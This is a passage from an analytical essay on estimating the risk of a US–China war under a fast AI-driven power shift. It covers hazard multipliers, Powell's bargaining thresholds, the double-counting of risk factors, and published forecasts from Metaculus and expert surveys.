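When β is 0.5, each year of the fast transition is more than twice as dangerous as a year of the slow one. The fast transition is still about half as likely to end in war, because the dangerous period lasts six years instead of 30. The break-even value of β is 1. Below that, a faster shift removes more risk by shortening the dangerous period than it adds by making each year more dangerous.

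The positions Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage take in the collection by Kreps and colleagues could therefore both be right. If β is between 0 and 1, a faster race carries more risk per year, as Brundage warns, but less risk in total, as Kreps suggests. The editors think the answer probably depends on whether competitive pressure has the effects Brundage describes and whether it also makes rivals less open with each other.

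Fogg's regressions give multipliers of 1.06 to 1.7 for a shift about four and a half times as fast as average, which correspond to a β between about 0.04 and 0.35. With a β that low, a faster transition is less likely to end in conflict than a slower one.

The formula assumes that the shift is faster only because it takes less time. If AI instead made the shift twice as large over the same 30 years, its speed would double but the dangerous period would not get shorter. With β at 0.5, the chance of war would rise from 45 to 57 percent.

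### What happens after the shift

Scaling the hazard this way also assumes that the danger ends when the shift does. A six-year transition leaves 24 more years in which the two countries could fight, and a fair comparison with the 30-year transition has to include them.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the hazard returns to 2 percent a year once the fast shift is complete. The chance of war over the 30 years is then 53 percent, compared with 45 percent for the slow transition. If the later hazard is 0.5 percent a year, the chance is 32 percent. The fast transition is safer over 30 years only if the later hazard is below about 1.4 percent a year.

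The later hazard could fall on either side of that line. Once a shift is complete, the declining state no longer has a reason to fight before it gets weaker. Kreps also expects that AGI, once it arrives, could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. But a much stronger state may make demands that its rival resists, and the rival may try to catch up, which would start another shift.

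The forecaster's deadline matters too. The chance that war starts within ten years is 18 percent in the slow transition and 25 percent in the fast one, even if the fast transition's annual hazard falls to 0.5 percent after the sixth year. A forecaster could reasonably think that fast AI progress makes war more likely by 2036 but less likely by 2056.

### Uncertain war costs

The duration condition derived earlier from Powell's model rules out lasting peace when the guarantees of the two states add up to more than there is to divide. Solving it for the cost of war, d, gives the most destructive war that a shift could still cause:

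d < 1 − 1/[1 − p + δ^T(p + Δ)]

In the earlier example, the states start out evenly matched (p = 0.5), the rising state's chance of winning increases by 40 points (Δ = 0.4), and the discount factor (δ) is 0.95. The limit is 23.8 percent of the disputed value for a two-year shift and 3.7 percent for a ten-year one. If the shift takes 20 years, the states could settle even if fighting cost nothing.

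A forecaster who doesn't know how destructive leaders expect a war to be might treat every value of d from 0 to 50 percent as equally likely. For the two-year shift, the condition for war holds when d is below 23.8 percent, so it has a 48 percent chance of holding. The chance is 7 percent for the ten-year shift and zero for the 20-year shift.

The forecaster also has to weight the durations. Suppose the two-year shift gets a weight of 10 percent, the ten-year shift 30 percent and the 20-year shift 60 percent. The total is 0.1 × 48 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 0, or about 7 percent. About two thirds of that comes from the two-year shift, which the forecaster considered least likely.

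The 7 percent figure is the share of the assumed cases in which the model allows no lasting settlement, not the probability of war over any period. Even in those cases, real states might avoid war by trading away some military power, and in the other 93 percent they could still fight because they misjudged each other's strength. The calculation also assumes that leaders see the shift coming. If they recognised a two-year shift early enough in only 40 percent of cases, the total would fall to about 4 percent.

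The result depends heavily on how patient the two states are. The next table keeps the same spread of war costs and changes only the discount factor. The weighted total covers the 2-, 10- and 20-year shifts, with the same weights as before.

| δ | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 48% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.98 | 53% | 38% | 18% | 0% | 28% |
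| 0.99 | 55% | 48% | 38% | 19% | 43% |

Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the total sixfold. It also reduces the two-year shift's share of the total to about an eighth, because slower shifts become nearly as dangerous.

The range of war costs matters just as much. If the forecaster spreads d from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 0.5, the 7 percent total halves. If war would always destroy more than 30 percent of the value, the condition never holds, however fast the shift. This would be true if leaders expected any war to become nuclear and didn't expect the shift to undermine nuclear deterrence. A forecaster who was 80 percent sure that leaders thought this way would multiply the 7 percent by 0.2 to get 1.4 percent.

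### Comparing the two methods

Turning these shares into a multiplier requires comparing a fast shift with the ordinary speed of past transitions, which a forecaster would have to estimate separately. If past transitions took 40 years and δ is 0.95, the condition holds in none of the slow cases, so calculating the multiplier would mean dividing by zero. If δ is 0.99, the condition holds in 19 percent of the 40-year cases and 48 percent of the ten-year cases, about 2.6 times as high a share. The ten-year transition also takes a quarter of the time, so if the shares were probabilities, its average yearly hazard would be about 13 times as high.

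To compare the two methods, a forecaster can treat the shares as probabilities and find the β that would produce the same change. For a shift that takes two years instead of ten, a fivefold increase in speed, that β is about 2.3 if δ is 0.95 and about 1.1 if δ is 0.99. The equivalent β can never be below 1, because compressing a shift of a given size never makes the condition harder to meet. Fogg's results imply a β below 0.4.

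The gap is so large partly because the methods measure different things. Powell's model isolates one cause of war, while the historical record includes wars that had little to do with a shift in power. If speed affects only preventive wars, its effect on all wars together will look small.

One compromise is to multiply only the part of the hazard that comes from the preventive motive. Suppose that part is a quarter of the total and the shift is five times faster. The overall multiplier is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 5^β, which is 2 when β is 1 and about 11 when β is 2.3. A forecaster who knew the preventive share would still need a good estimate of β, and the share itself is hard to estimate, even for a war as well documented as the First World War.

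### Speeds outside the historical record

Both methods become less reliable when the shift is unlike any in the past. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that predictions can depend more on the choice of model the further they are from the data. Their example is a study of how inflation affects a US president's approval rating. The historical data can support a fairly certain estimate for a 2-percentage-point rise in inflation. The fitted equation also gives an answer for a 200-point rise, but that answer comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the relationship.

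The proof compares two models that fit equally well where there is plenty of data. If neither curve is infinitely steep, the largest possible gap between their predictions grows in proportion to the distance from the data. The predictions may not diverge, but the data can't rule it out. Confidence intervals don't solve the problem because they are calculated as if the model were correct. King and Zeng add that looking for a better-fitting model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question.

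Speed multipliers have the same problem. Suppose the only solid finding is that a shift 4.5 times faster than usual raises the yearly hazard by a factor of 1.7, the top of the range from Fogg's results. At least three simple rules fit this finding. AI might compress a 40-year transition into two years, which is a 20-fold increase in speed. At that speed the rules give very different multipliers:

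- 2.9 if the multiplier is a power of speed, as in s^β
- 4.8 if it rises in a straight line
- 18 if it rises exponentially

Fogg's data include some very fast shifts, but too few to settle which rule is right. The choice of curve makes only a modest difference within his data. Over the full range of speeds, the yearly risk rises by 6.4 percentage points with a straight line and by about 8 with a more flexible curve. The two estimates may not stay this close at higher speeds.

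It is also unclear where an AI-driven shift would fall on Fogg's scale. New data centres would raise the electricity figures in his index, but a software breakthrough might not show up at all. A software-driven shift between two nuclear-armed great powers would be unfamiliar even if its speed had precedents.

Other researchers disputed King and Zeng's tests for spotting extreme predictions. The reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, defends using these data-based tests whenever a researcher is unsure of the true form of the relationship, which is usually the case. Someone certain that Powell's model describes US and Chinese leaders could use it for a power shift of any speed. But the table of discount factors shows that this certainty would help little unless they also knew how patient those leaders are.

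### Capping and shrinking the multiplier

A forecaster can limit the error from a bad rule by capping the multiplier. Without a cap, the results can be absurd. If β is 1.5 and the shift runs 20 times faster, the multiplier is 89, and a hazard of 2 percent a year rises so much that the average wait for war is less than seven months.

Bargaining theory also supports a ceiling. With δ at 0.95 and the same spread of war costs, the condition holds in 48 percent of cases for a two-year shift and 57 percent for an overnight one. Once a shift is this fast, extra speed adds little, because the rising state already has almost no time to compensate its rival.

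A natural cap is 3, the multiplier estimated earlier for the fastest shift in Fogg's data. Using it means assuming that an AI-driven shift would be no more dangerous than that one. This assumption is a cautious use of the data, but the data can't confirm it.

Shrinking means pulling an uncertain estimate towards a default value, here a multiplier of 1. A forecaster can do this by raising the multiplier to a power between 0 and 1, using a smaller power when the evidence is weaker. With a power of one quarter, multipliers of 2.9, 4.8 and 18 become about 1.3, 1.5 and 2.1. The choice of rule then matters much less, but the forecaster has to choose the power by judgment.

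Shrinking the multiplier can also hide a small chance of a very high risk of war. Suppose a forecaster gives the exponential rule a 25 percent chance of being right and otherwise expects speed to have no effect on the yearly hazard. For a two-year transition that starts from 2 percent a year, the chance of war is 51 percent if the exponential rule is right and 4 percent if it isn't. The weighted average is 16 percent, twice the 8 percent that the shrunken multiplier gives. Averaging is better when the forecaster can list the possibilities and give them believable weights, while shrinking is more useful when the forecaster distrusts the whole list.

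### War, strikes and sabotage

The right multiplier also depends on which event the forecaster is predicting. A state that fears a rival's AI programme could sabotage it instead of starting a full war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks and the poisoning of AI models to the destruction of data centres or the supply chains for AI chips.

States lose much less from sabotage than from war, so a smaller or slower shift could provoke sabotage. For a rough estimate, a forecaster can rerun the threshold calculation with d spread between 0 and 0.1 and δ at 0.95. The condition then holds in every two-year case and in 37 percent of the ten-year cases. With the same weights as before, the total rises from 7 to 21 percent.

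That calculation exaggerates the appeal of sabotage, because a cyberattack, unlike a war in Powell's model, may only delay the shift. Suppose the declining state would get half of the disputed value each year before the shift and a tenth afterwards. Delaying the shift by one year would gain it 40 percent of a single year's value. With δ at 0.95, the total over all years is worth 20 times one year's value, so the gain is at most 2 percent of the total. If the state would lose a quarter of the total in a war, an 8 percent chance of escalation would cancel the gain. Sabotage is attractive only if it causes long delays or is very unlikely to escalate.

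Secrecy makes escalation less likely. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a large military strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert. A state can't easily deter covert attacks by threatening punishment if it may never learn who was responsible.

More sabotage could make war more or less likely. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the threat of sabotage might persuade states to avoid provocative AI development, which would remove a reason for war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which is the information problem in Fearon's theory.

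The starting rate has to match the event as well. Fogg used a database that grades disputes from 1 to 5, where 4 is a use of force and 5 is a use of force with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He combined grades 4 and 5 because he wasn't trying to explain how severe conflicts become. A missile strike on an empty data centre would therefore count as a war in his data but not in Allison's, and a covert cyberattack would probably count in neither. If a forecaster applies a multiplier for sabotage to a historical rate for major war, the result will be too high.

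### The case for no adjustment

Given how much these results vary, a forecaster might prefer to leave the historical rate alone. The strongest reason to do so is nuclear deterrence, because the threshold method gives no added risk when leaders expect war to be destructive enough. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why AGI might not change this. A state planning to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons could never test the plan under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, randomize its movements, disconnect vital systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

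Several historical estimates of the effect of speed are close to zero, which gives some further support for not applying a multiplier. A multiplier based on such weak evidence might also make a forecast less accurate, especially if the forecaster chose the rule for setting it after deciding how worried to be.

But "no adjustment" could mean keeping either the yearly hazard or the total chance of war at its historical level. In the 30-year example, keeping the total at 45 percent means multiplying the yearly hazard by five, so a forecaster still has to decide how speed affects the risk.

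Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war over AGI is improbable, but this is a claim about absolute risk, so it doesn't establish how much AI multiplies the risk either. If AI raised the yearly risk of a US–China war from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, the correct multiplier would be 3, even though war would still be unlikely in any given year.

Some analysts think the risk is higher. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's bargaining theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. He argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. His argument shows how such a war could start, but the same theory predicts peace when war would be destructive enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether leaders would believe that their nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

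Uncertainty about β is not in itself a good reason to use a multiplier of 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. For a shift five times faster, the multiplier would be about 2.24 or 0.45, which averages 1.34. The forecaster should therefore raise the yearly hazard by about a third, despite having no view on whether speed increases or reduces it. The average is above 1 because multiplying the hazard by 2.24 adds more than dividing it by 2.24 removes. If the forecaster instead thought multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 were equally likely, the average would be exactly 1.

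## How the same risk gets counted twice

Some starting rates already include part of the danger from fast shifts, so a speed multiplier of 1.5 can be right for one starting rate and far too high for another. Double-counting occurs when the same evidence or risk factor raises an estimate more than once. To avoid double-counting, a forecaster needs a multiplier equal to the risk in the case at hand divided by the risk already included in the starting rate.

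People make this mistake with all kinds of evidence. In an example on the website Read the Sequences, someone judges that the evidence favors the guilt of a country called Sylvania by three to one. Whenever a new argument for Sylvania's innocence comes up, this person goes over the old evidence again and becomes more certain of its guilt. Someone who began undecided should be 75 percent confident after counting the evidence once. Counting it twice gives 90 percent and three times gives 96 percent, although the person has learned nothing new.

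Forecasters risk counting the same factor twice whenever they start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of a case. Econlib's *outside first* (2015) quotes a passage from the book *Superforecasting* that recommends this method for guessing whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. About 62 percent of American households do, so the forecaster starts there and then considers what is known about the family. Suppose the Renzettis have a garden, and families with gardens are twice as likely to own pets as families without. Doubling 62 percent gives an impossible 124 percent, because the 62 percent already includes families with gardens.

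### Fast shifts in the historical rate

Allison's team set out to study rapid power transitions. The Belfer Center defines the project's independent variable, the factor whose effect it studies, as "a rapid shift in the balance of power" between a ruling state and a rising rival. *The Thucydides Trap, Updated* (Mandel 2016) likewise summarises the sixteen cases as rapid shifts in relative power. Because Allison's war rate already comes from rapid shifts, a forecaster who multiplies it because AI will shift power quickly counts some of that speed twice.

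Suppose that half the years in a reference class belong to slow shifts, with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and half belong to fast shifts, with a hazard of 3 percent. A simple count of wars would show only the average, 2 percent. An AI-driven shift that resembles the fast cases should be assigned 3 percent, which is 1.5 times the average. But a forecaster who has read that fast shifts are three times as dangerous as slow ones might multiply the average by 3 and get 6 percent. Over ten years, this mistake raises the estimated chance of war from 26 to 46 percent.

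The ratio of 3 compares fast shifts with slow ones, so it gives the right answer only when the starting rate comes entirely from slow shifts. If fast shifts are r times as dangerous as slow ones and make up a share f of the years, the correct multiplier for a fast shift is:

r/(1 − f + fr)

The next table applies this formula with r equal to 3.

| Share of years with fast shifts | Average hazard | Correct multiplier | Hazard after multiplying by 3 |
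|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 2 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 3% | 1 | 9% |

The share of fast shifts has to be measured in years, because the hazard is a yearly rate. If a class contains equal numbers of 40-year slow transitions and 10-year fast ones, fast shifts account for only about a fifth of the years. The average hazard is then 1.4 percent a year, and the multiplier for a fast shift is about 2.1.

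The remedy is to normalise the multipliers so that they average 1 across the reference class. In the half-and-half example, slow shifts get 0.5 and fast shifts get 1.5. Epidemiologists do this routinely when they estimate one person's risk of disease from the rate in a population. *iCARE* (Pal Choudhury, Maas and colleagues, 2020) describes software that divides the population's rate by the average relative risk to get a baseline hazard, then multiplies that baseline by the person's own relative risk.

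*Breast cancer risk prediction and individualised screening based on common genetic variation* describes another, older way to calculate the baseline. The method multiplies the population's rate by one minus the "population attributable risk", the share of cases that would disappear if everyone had the lowest level of risk. In the power-shift example, that share is one half, because the average hazard would fall from 2 to 1 percent if every shift were slow. The baseline is therefore 1 percent, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct 3 percent.

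Nobody has measured how common rapid shifts were among Allison's cases, as epidemiologists can do for a risk factor by surveying a population. The Belfer Center describes the cases as rapid, which suggests a multiplier near the bottom of the table, unless AI would shift power faster than even the fast cases did. If a forecaster thought such a shift warranted a war rate of 4.5 percent a year, the multiplier on a 2 percent average would be 2.25.

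Fogg's regressions give multipliers of 1.06 to 1.7 for a fast shift relative to the average shift among nearly all pairs of states, most of which were barely changing in relative power. Applying these multipliers to Allison's rate assumes that his rising powers rose no faster than that average.

### Risk factors that occur together

States in a fast power transition are often also hostile, close to equal in strength and racing to build weapons. A forecaster who applies a separate multiplier for each of these factors can greatly exaggerate the risk. The next table shows an invented history in which fast shifts and arms races usually coincide.

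| Conditions | Share of years | Yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shift, no arms race | 40% | 1% |
| Fast shift, no arms race | 10% | 1.5% |
| Slow shift, arms race | 10% | 2% |
| Fast shift, arms race | 40% | 3% |

In this history, a fast shift multiplies the risk by 1.5 and an arms race doubles it. But comparing all the fast years with all the slow ones gives average risks of 2.7 and 1.2 percent, a ratio of 2.25, which is too high because most of the fast years also had an arms race. Comparing all the years with an arms race to all the years without one gives a ratio of about 2.5, which is too high for the same reason.

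Multiplying the two ratios gives 5.7, although a year with both factors is only three times as dangerous as a year with neither. If the forecaster then multiplies the average risk of about 2 percent by 5.7, the forecast is 11 percent a year instead of 3 percent.

To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the factors jointly, by comparing fast and slow shifts among pairs of states that are otherwise alike. Pal Choudhury and colleagues tell users of their software to supply relative risks that are already adjusted for the other factors in the model. Family history, for example, predicts disease partly because relatives share genes, so the software can reduce the weight on family history when a user adds genetic data. It reduces that weight more when the genes explain more of the inherited risk.

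In Fogg's results, more than a quarter of the apparent effect of speed similarly overlaps with relevance and the gap in power. The estimated effect of going from the slowest to the fastest shift falls from 12.2 to 8.9 percentage points once he controls for those two factors.

Arms races are harder to separate from speed. Because Fogg's index counts military spending, an arms race can appear in his data as a fast shift. It is also unclear how arms races contribute to war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. If an arms race makes war more likely in its own right, it needs its own multiplier. If it is dangerous only because it shifts power quickly, the multiplier for speed already covers it. If hostility causes both arms races and wars, a forecaster who has already allowed for hostility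 should add nothing for the arms race.

Hanania accuses Allison of a related error, omitted variable bias, in which a study credits one factor with the effects of another that it left out.

In a US–China forecast, the risk from AI is likely to overlap with the risk of war over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. A forecaster who has raised their estimate of the risk of war over Taiwan because of its chip factories has already counted part of the risk from AI.

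### Forecasts that already allow for AI

Beck points out in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that people often use "base rate" interchangeably with terms such as "prior probability". The difference matters when the starting figure comes from an expert or a crowd. An expert's estimate can serve as a prior probability, but it isn't a base rate, because the expert has probably considered current conditions, including AI.

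If the expert expects her estimate to rise later, she should already have raised it, as *Forecasting forecasts* (2015) explains. If she thinks AI will probably make war more likely, her current estimate should therefore already include that. Someone else has a reason to adjust her estimate only if they disagree with her about AI or know something she didn't.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a fast shift, and puts the yearly risk of war at 3 percent if it happens and 1 percent if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.6 percent. A reader who multiplies this by 1.5 to allow for AI gets 2.4 percent, but the estimate already includes the risk from a fast shift. If the reader agrees with the expert about AI, the estimate should stay at 1.6 percent. If the reader thinks the chance of a fast shift is 60 percent, it should rise to 2.2 percent, entirely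 because they disagree about that chance.

The same caution applies to the low probability of war in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash reached that estimate by considering how AGI might tempt states to attack, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a pre-AI figure and apply an AI multiplier.

Asking an expert is the best way to find out what they assumed. The expert can give the probability of a fast shift, the risk of war if it happens and the risk if it doesn't. If the answers are 30, 3 and 1 percent but the expert's overall estimate is 1 percent, that estimate leaves out the extra risk from AI. If the expert can't be asked, the date of the forecast and any published reasoning may offer clues.

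Agreement among many forecasters can also mislead. According to *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), forecasts can depend on each other because experts use the same information or similar methods. The paper's main model assumes that all the experts' errors are equally large and that every pair is equally correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, an average of ten forecasts is only as accurate as an average of about 1.8 independent ones. Even an average of a thousand would be no more accurate than an average of two independent ones. If ten people raise their estimates after reading the same warning about AI, someone who has also read it should not treat their agreement as ten new pieces of evidence.

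### One probability in two places

A forecaster can count AI twice without using anyone else's estimate. Suppose the forecaster gives fast AI a 30 percent chance, works out the same weighted risk of 1.6 percent, and then multiplies that total by 1.5 because AI might shift power quickly. The possibility of fast AI has raised the estimate twice, once through the weight and once through the multiplier.

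Even with AI taken into account, the correct figure of 1.6 percent is lower than the historical average of 2 percent. This is because half the years in the historical class had fast shifts, while this forecaster puts the chance of one now at only 30 percent.

Writing the forecast as a sum over the possible speeds makes this error easier to avoid:

P(war) = sum over speeds of P(war given speed) × P(speed)

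Every probability of war has to cover the same period. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of war within ten years at 12 percent for a two-year shift, 8 percent for a ten-year shift and 5 percent for a 20-year shift. With weights of 10, 30 and 60 percent, the total is 1.2 + 2.4 + 3.0, or 6.6 percent. This final estimate already accounts for speed, so the forecaster shouldn't multiply it by another speed adjustment.

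If AI then progressed faster than expected, the forecaster might move ten percentage points of weight from the 20-year shift to the two-year shift, which would raise the total to 7.3 percent. The news would also justify raising the 12 percent figure, but only if it showed that a two-year shift would be more dangerous than the forecaster had thought.

The forecaster should also count each of the other doubts only once. Doubt about whether AI will shift power quickly affects the weight given to each speed, while doubt about whether leaders would notice the shift, or would trust their nuclear deterrent, affects the chance of war at each speed. That chance should also include the effects of whatever usually accompanies a shift of that speed, such as an arms race or a crisis over Taiwan, so they shouldn't add separate multipliers for those.

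### Discounting too much

A forecaster who worries too much about overlap can throw away real information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives the example of a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should give a two-thirds chance that it is the two-headed coin. Their combined estimate should still be two thirds if they watched the same flip, but four fifths if they watched different flips, because they have then seen two heads between them. The individual forecasts are the same either way, so nobody can combine them correctly without knowing how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

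Averaging forecasts can hide new information in the same way. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a weighted average gives the right weight to information that forecasters share but too little to what each knows privately. Suppose two analysts both start from a 2 percent risk of war. One learns something about Chinese military plans that doubles the odds, and the other learns something unrelated about American politics that also doubles them. Each now reports about 3.9 percent, so their average is also about 3.9 percent, but someone who knew both facts should say about 7.5 percent.

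*Partial Information Framework* (2015) shows how to measure this overlap from the forecasts themselves. The method assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 20 percent happen 20 percent of the time. Wars between great powers are too rare for anyone to check this, so a forecaster has to judge the overlap from what each person knew.

In the half-and-half example, reducing the speed multiplier from 3 to 1.5 removes all the overlap with the historical rate. A forecaster who then cuts it to 1 because the historical cases already include fast shifts corrects for the same overlap twice and treats a fast shift as if it were an average one.

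A multiplier based only on the dangers of speed also leaves out ways AI could make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues, who mainly warn about an AI race, list several. AI-driven growth might ease tensions and reduce scarcity, and AI could help states monitor arms control agreements. AGI might be less prone than people to the biases and emotions that cause miscalculation. It might also help states make binding commitments, which would lessen the commitment problem.

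In a collection by her and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that leaders could use AGI to simulate, before acting, how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. She assumes that governments can observe signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training, but accepts that a state hoping for a temporary lead might prefer secrecy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control would work, because civilian and military AI are often so similar that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets.

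Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and if she is right, its calming effects would come too late for a ten-year forecast. If they came in time, they could offset much of the adjustment for speed. Suppose half of the 3 percent hazard in a fast shift comes from misjudgment and AI reduces that half by 40 percent. The hazard then falls to 2.4 percent, and the multiplier on the 2 percent average falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

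AI could also increase the risk of war in ways that don't depend on a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also think states losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A forecaster would have to add the effect of shorter decision times separately, but automation driven by a state's fear of decline belongs with the risk from the power shift.

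Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways governments could discourage an attack on AI projects: protecting them, threatening retaliation and reassuring rivals. Patell and Guest think reassurance might work even if it only made rivals somewhat more confident that the United States would not threaten their survival. But past governments also used protection, threats and reassurance, so historical war rates already include the effects. A forecaster should lower the estimate only for measures that go beyond those. Similarly, a rate taken from the years since 1945 already includes the effect of nuclear deterrence, so lowering it again for deterrence would count the same protection twice.

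## What published forecasts of US–China war include

Published forecasts of a US–China war are an alternative to historical rates. Most come from people who already knew about AI, so multiplying them to account for AI may count its effect twice. Forecasts conditional on whether or when AGI arrives would help show how much AI has already changed these numbers, but searches up to October 2026 found no public ones for a US–China war. The closest substitute is a forecast of world war in the years after AGI, which implies a multiplier of about 0.8 to 2, depending on how one reads the question.

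### Forecasts of war before 2035

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates into a community prediction. Its users MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) wrote the main question on this subject, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* The community prediction was 15 percent in about 2022 and had fallen to 9 percent by December 2024, with 433 forecasters and a range of 5 to 20 percent. In autumn 2025 it was 12 percent, according to a list beside a China–Russia question by havlickova.blanka (2021). The latest value found, in mid-November 2025, was 15 percent, with 575 forecasters.

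The time left before 2035 shrank over those years, so the same percentage implies a higher yearly risk in a later forecast. The 2022 forecast of 15 percent works out to about 1.3 percent a year, the December 2024 forecast of 9 percent to 0.9 percent, and the November 2025 forecast of 15 percent to 1.8 percent. The implied yearly risk doubled in the last eleven months of that period. AI probably explains little of that increase, because the news stories Metaculus displayed beside the question in November 2025 were about Taiwan, arms sales and Chinese threats to an American ally. A doubling is also as large as many of the speed multipliers that the historical evidence supports.

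A question with a shorter time horizon shows the effect of time more clearly. On *Will there be active warfare between the United States and China before 2027?*, the Metaculus community prediction fell from 4 percent in December 2024 to 2.5 percent in November 2025. The drop reflects the shorter time remaining rather than growing optimism, since the yearly rate barely moved, from about 2.0 percent to about 2.2 percent.

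In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a US–China war before 2050 was 15 percent, the same as the forecast for 2035, which would leave no additional risk between 2035 and 2050. Only 60 people had answered the 2050 question, about a tenth as many as had answered the 2035 one, so the most likely explanation is that the two groups disagree. Anyone who wants a US–China starting rate from Metaculus has to decide whether to trust the 2035 group, whose forecast works out to 1.8 percent a year, or the 2050 group, whose forecast works out to 0.7 percent.

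### What counts as war

Metaculus users also forecast whether armed conflict between the two countries will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. The community prediction was 44.5 percent in January 2025, with 79 forecasters. By October 2025 it was 49 percent, according to a list beside Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025). The October figure works out to about 2.7 percent a year, four times the rate from the question about war before 2050.

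Taken together, the two forecasts imply that fewer than one in three conflicts with 100 deaths would become a war. That fraction is rough because the forecasts came from small, different groups, but it shows how much the threshold matters, and an AI multiplier that is right for a naval clash could be wrong for a war.

The betting site Polymarket had a market with an even lower threshold, any use of force between American and Chinese forces before 2027. It reportedly stood at 7 percent in May 2026, or about 11 percent a year, well above even Fogg's rates for any use of force. That price may be too high, because the market was small and betting against unlikely events pays badly. A trader who thought the true chance was 2 percent could expect to earn only about 5 percent by holding the bet until the end of the year.

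Forecasters put the chance of nuclear war much lower. The research organisation Open Nuclear Network (2026) worked with the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, to estimate the chance of a US–China nuclear exchange by 2030. The experts' baseline was 1.3 percent, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. On Metaculus, 28 people put the chance of nuclear conflict involving the United States, China or Taiwan before 2035 at 1.5 percent, a tenth of the figure for a US–China war.

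That gap matters for Powell's threshold. If leaders shared the crowd's view that nine wars in ten would stay conventional, they would expect war to be much less destructive than if they thought nuclear escalation was certain. A fast power shift could then be more dangerous than the argument from nuclear deterrence implies. But leaders may not share that view, and even a one in ten chance of nuclear war might deter them.

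### Taiwan and the expert surveys

Forecasts about Taiwan are more common, partly because the events are more specific. Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus* page reports a 10 percent chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026. In December 2025 the consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page was a 1 percent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months. Doubling that to cover a year gives 2 percent, a fifth of the Metaculus figure, although the Metaculus figure may also include attacks on smaller islands.

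In October 2024 the community prediction on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) was 65 percent for a military response, from 1,260 forecasters. This figure can't simply be multiplied by the 10 percent, because it assumes an invasion, and much of the 10 percent could be blockades or limited attacks. Multiplying them would give a 6.5 percent chance of American military involvement in 2026, more than three times the yearly rate implied by the forecast of war before 2035. Even a military response might fall short of war with China.

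Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, has questions on incidents around Taiwan, but searches there found no forecast of a US–China war. In March 2026 its forecasters gave a 23 percent chance that Taiwan would accuse China of landing troops on the Pratas Islands without permission before 2027, according to *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic of* (2026). Another question, about a clash between Taiwanese and Chinese forces, requires only two deaths but excludes cyberattacks alone, so an AI-enabled cyberattack by itself would not count, even if that were the most likely way for AI to cause a confrontation.

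Expert surveys usually don't measure the probability of war. Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) covers an Atlantic Council survey of about 450 geopolitics experts from 72 countries. According to The Star's *China could overtake the US economically* (2026), 58 percent of them expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, with the United States likely to remain the strongest militarily. So most respondents expected China to overtake the United States economically without the shift in military strength that matters in the bargaining models. The 58 percent is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure how confident each one was.

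Defense Priorities, an American think tank, asked 51 experts how likely China is to invade Taiwan within five years. The answer choices in its *Expert Survey* run from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and converting those into a yearly rate requires guessing what probability each respondent meant.

More than 600 experts answered a Council on Foreign Relations survey about conflicts that might begin or worsen in 2026. They gave 28 of the 30 scenarios at least a 50 percent chance, including a crisis between China and Taiwan, though such a crisis can end without fighting. The survey lists an AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure as a separate risk from the Taiwan crisis, so some experts may not have considered how one would affect the other.

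### An estimate built from history

In about 2022, the researcher Stephen Clare estimated a 45 percent chance of a war between any great powers by 2100. That is about 0.8 percent a year for all pairs of great powers together. He combined the historical rate of great-power war with the possibility that the rate fell by 80 percent after 1945. His estimate ranges from 35 to 55 percent, depending on how plausible he considers a constant rate before taking the long peace since 1945 into account.

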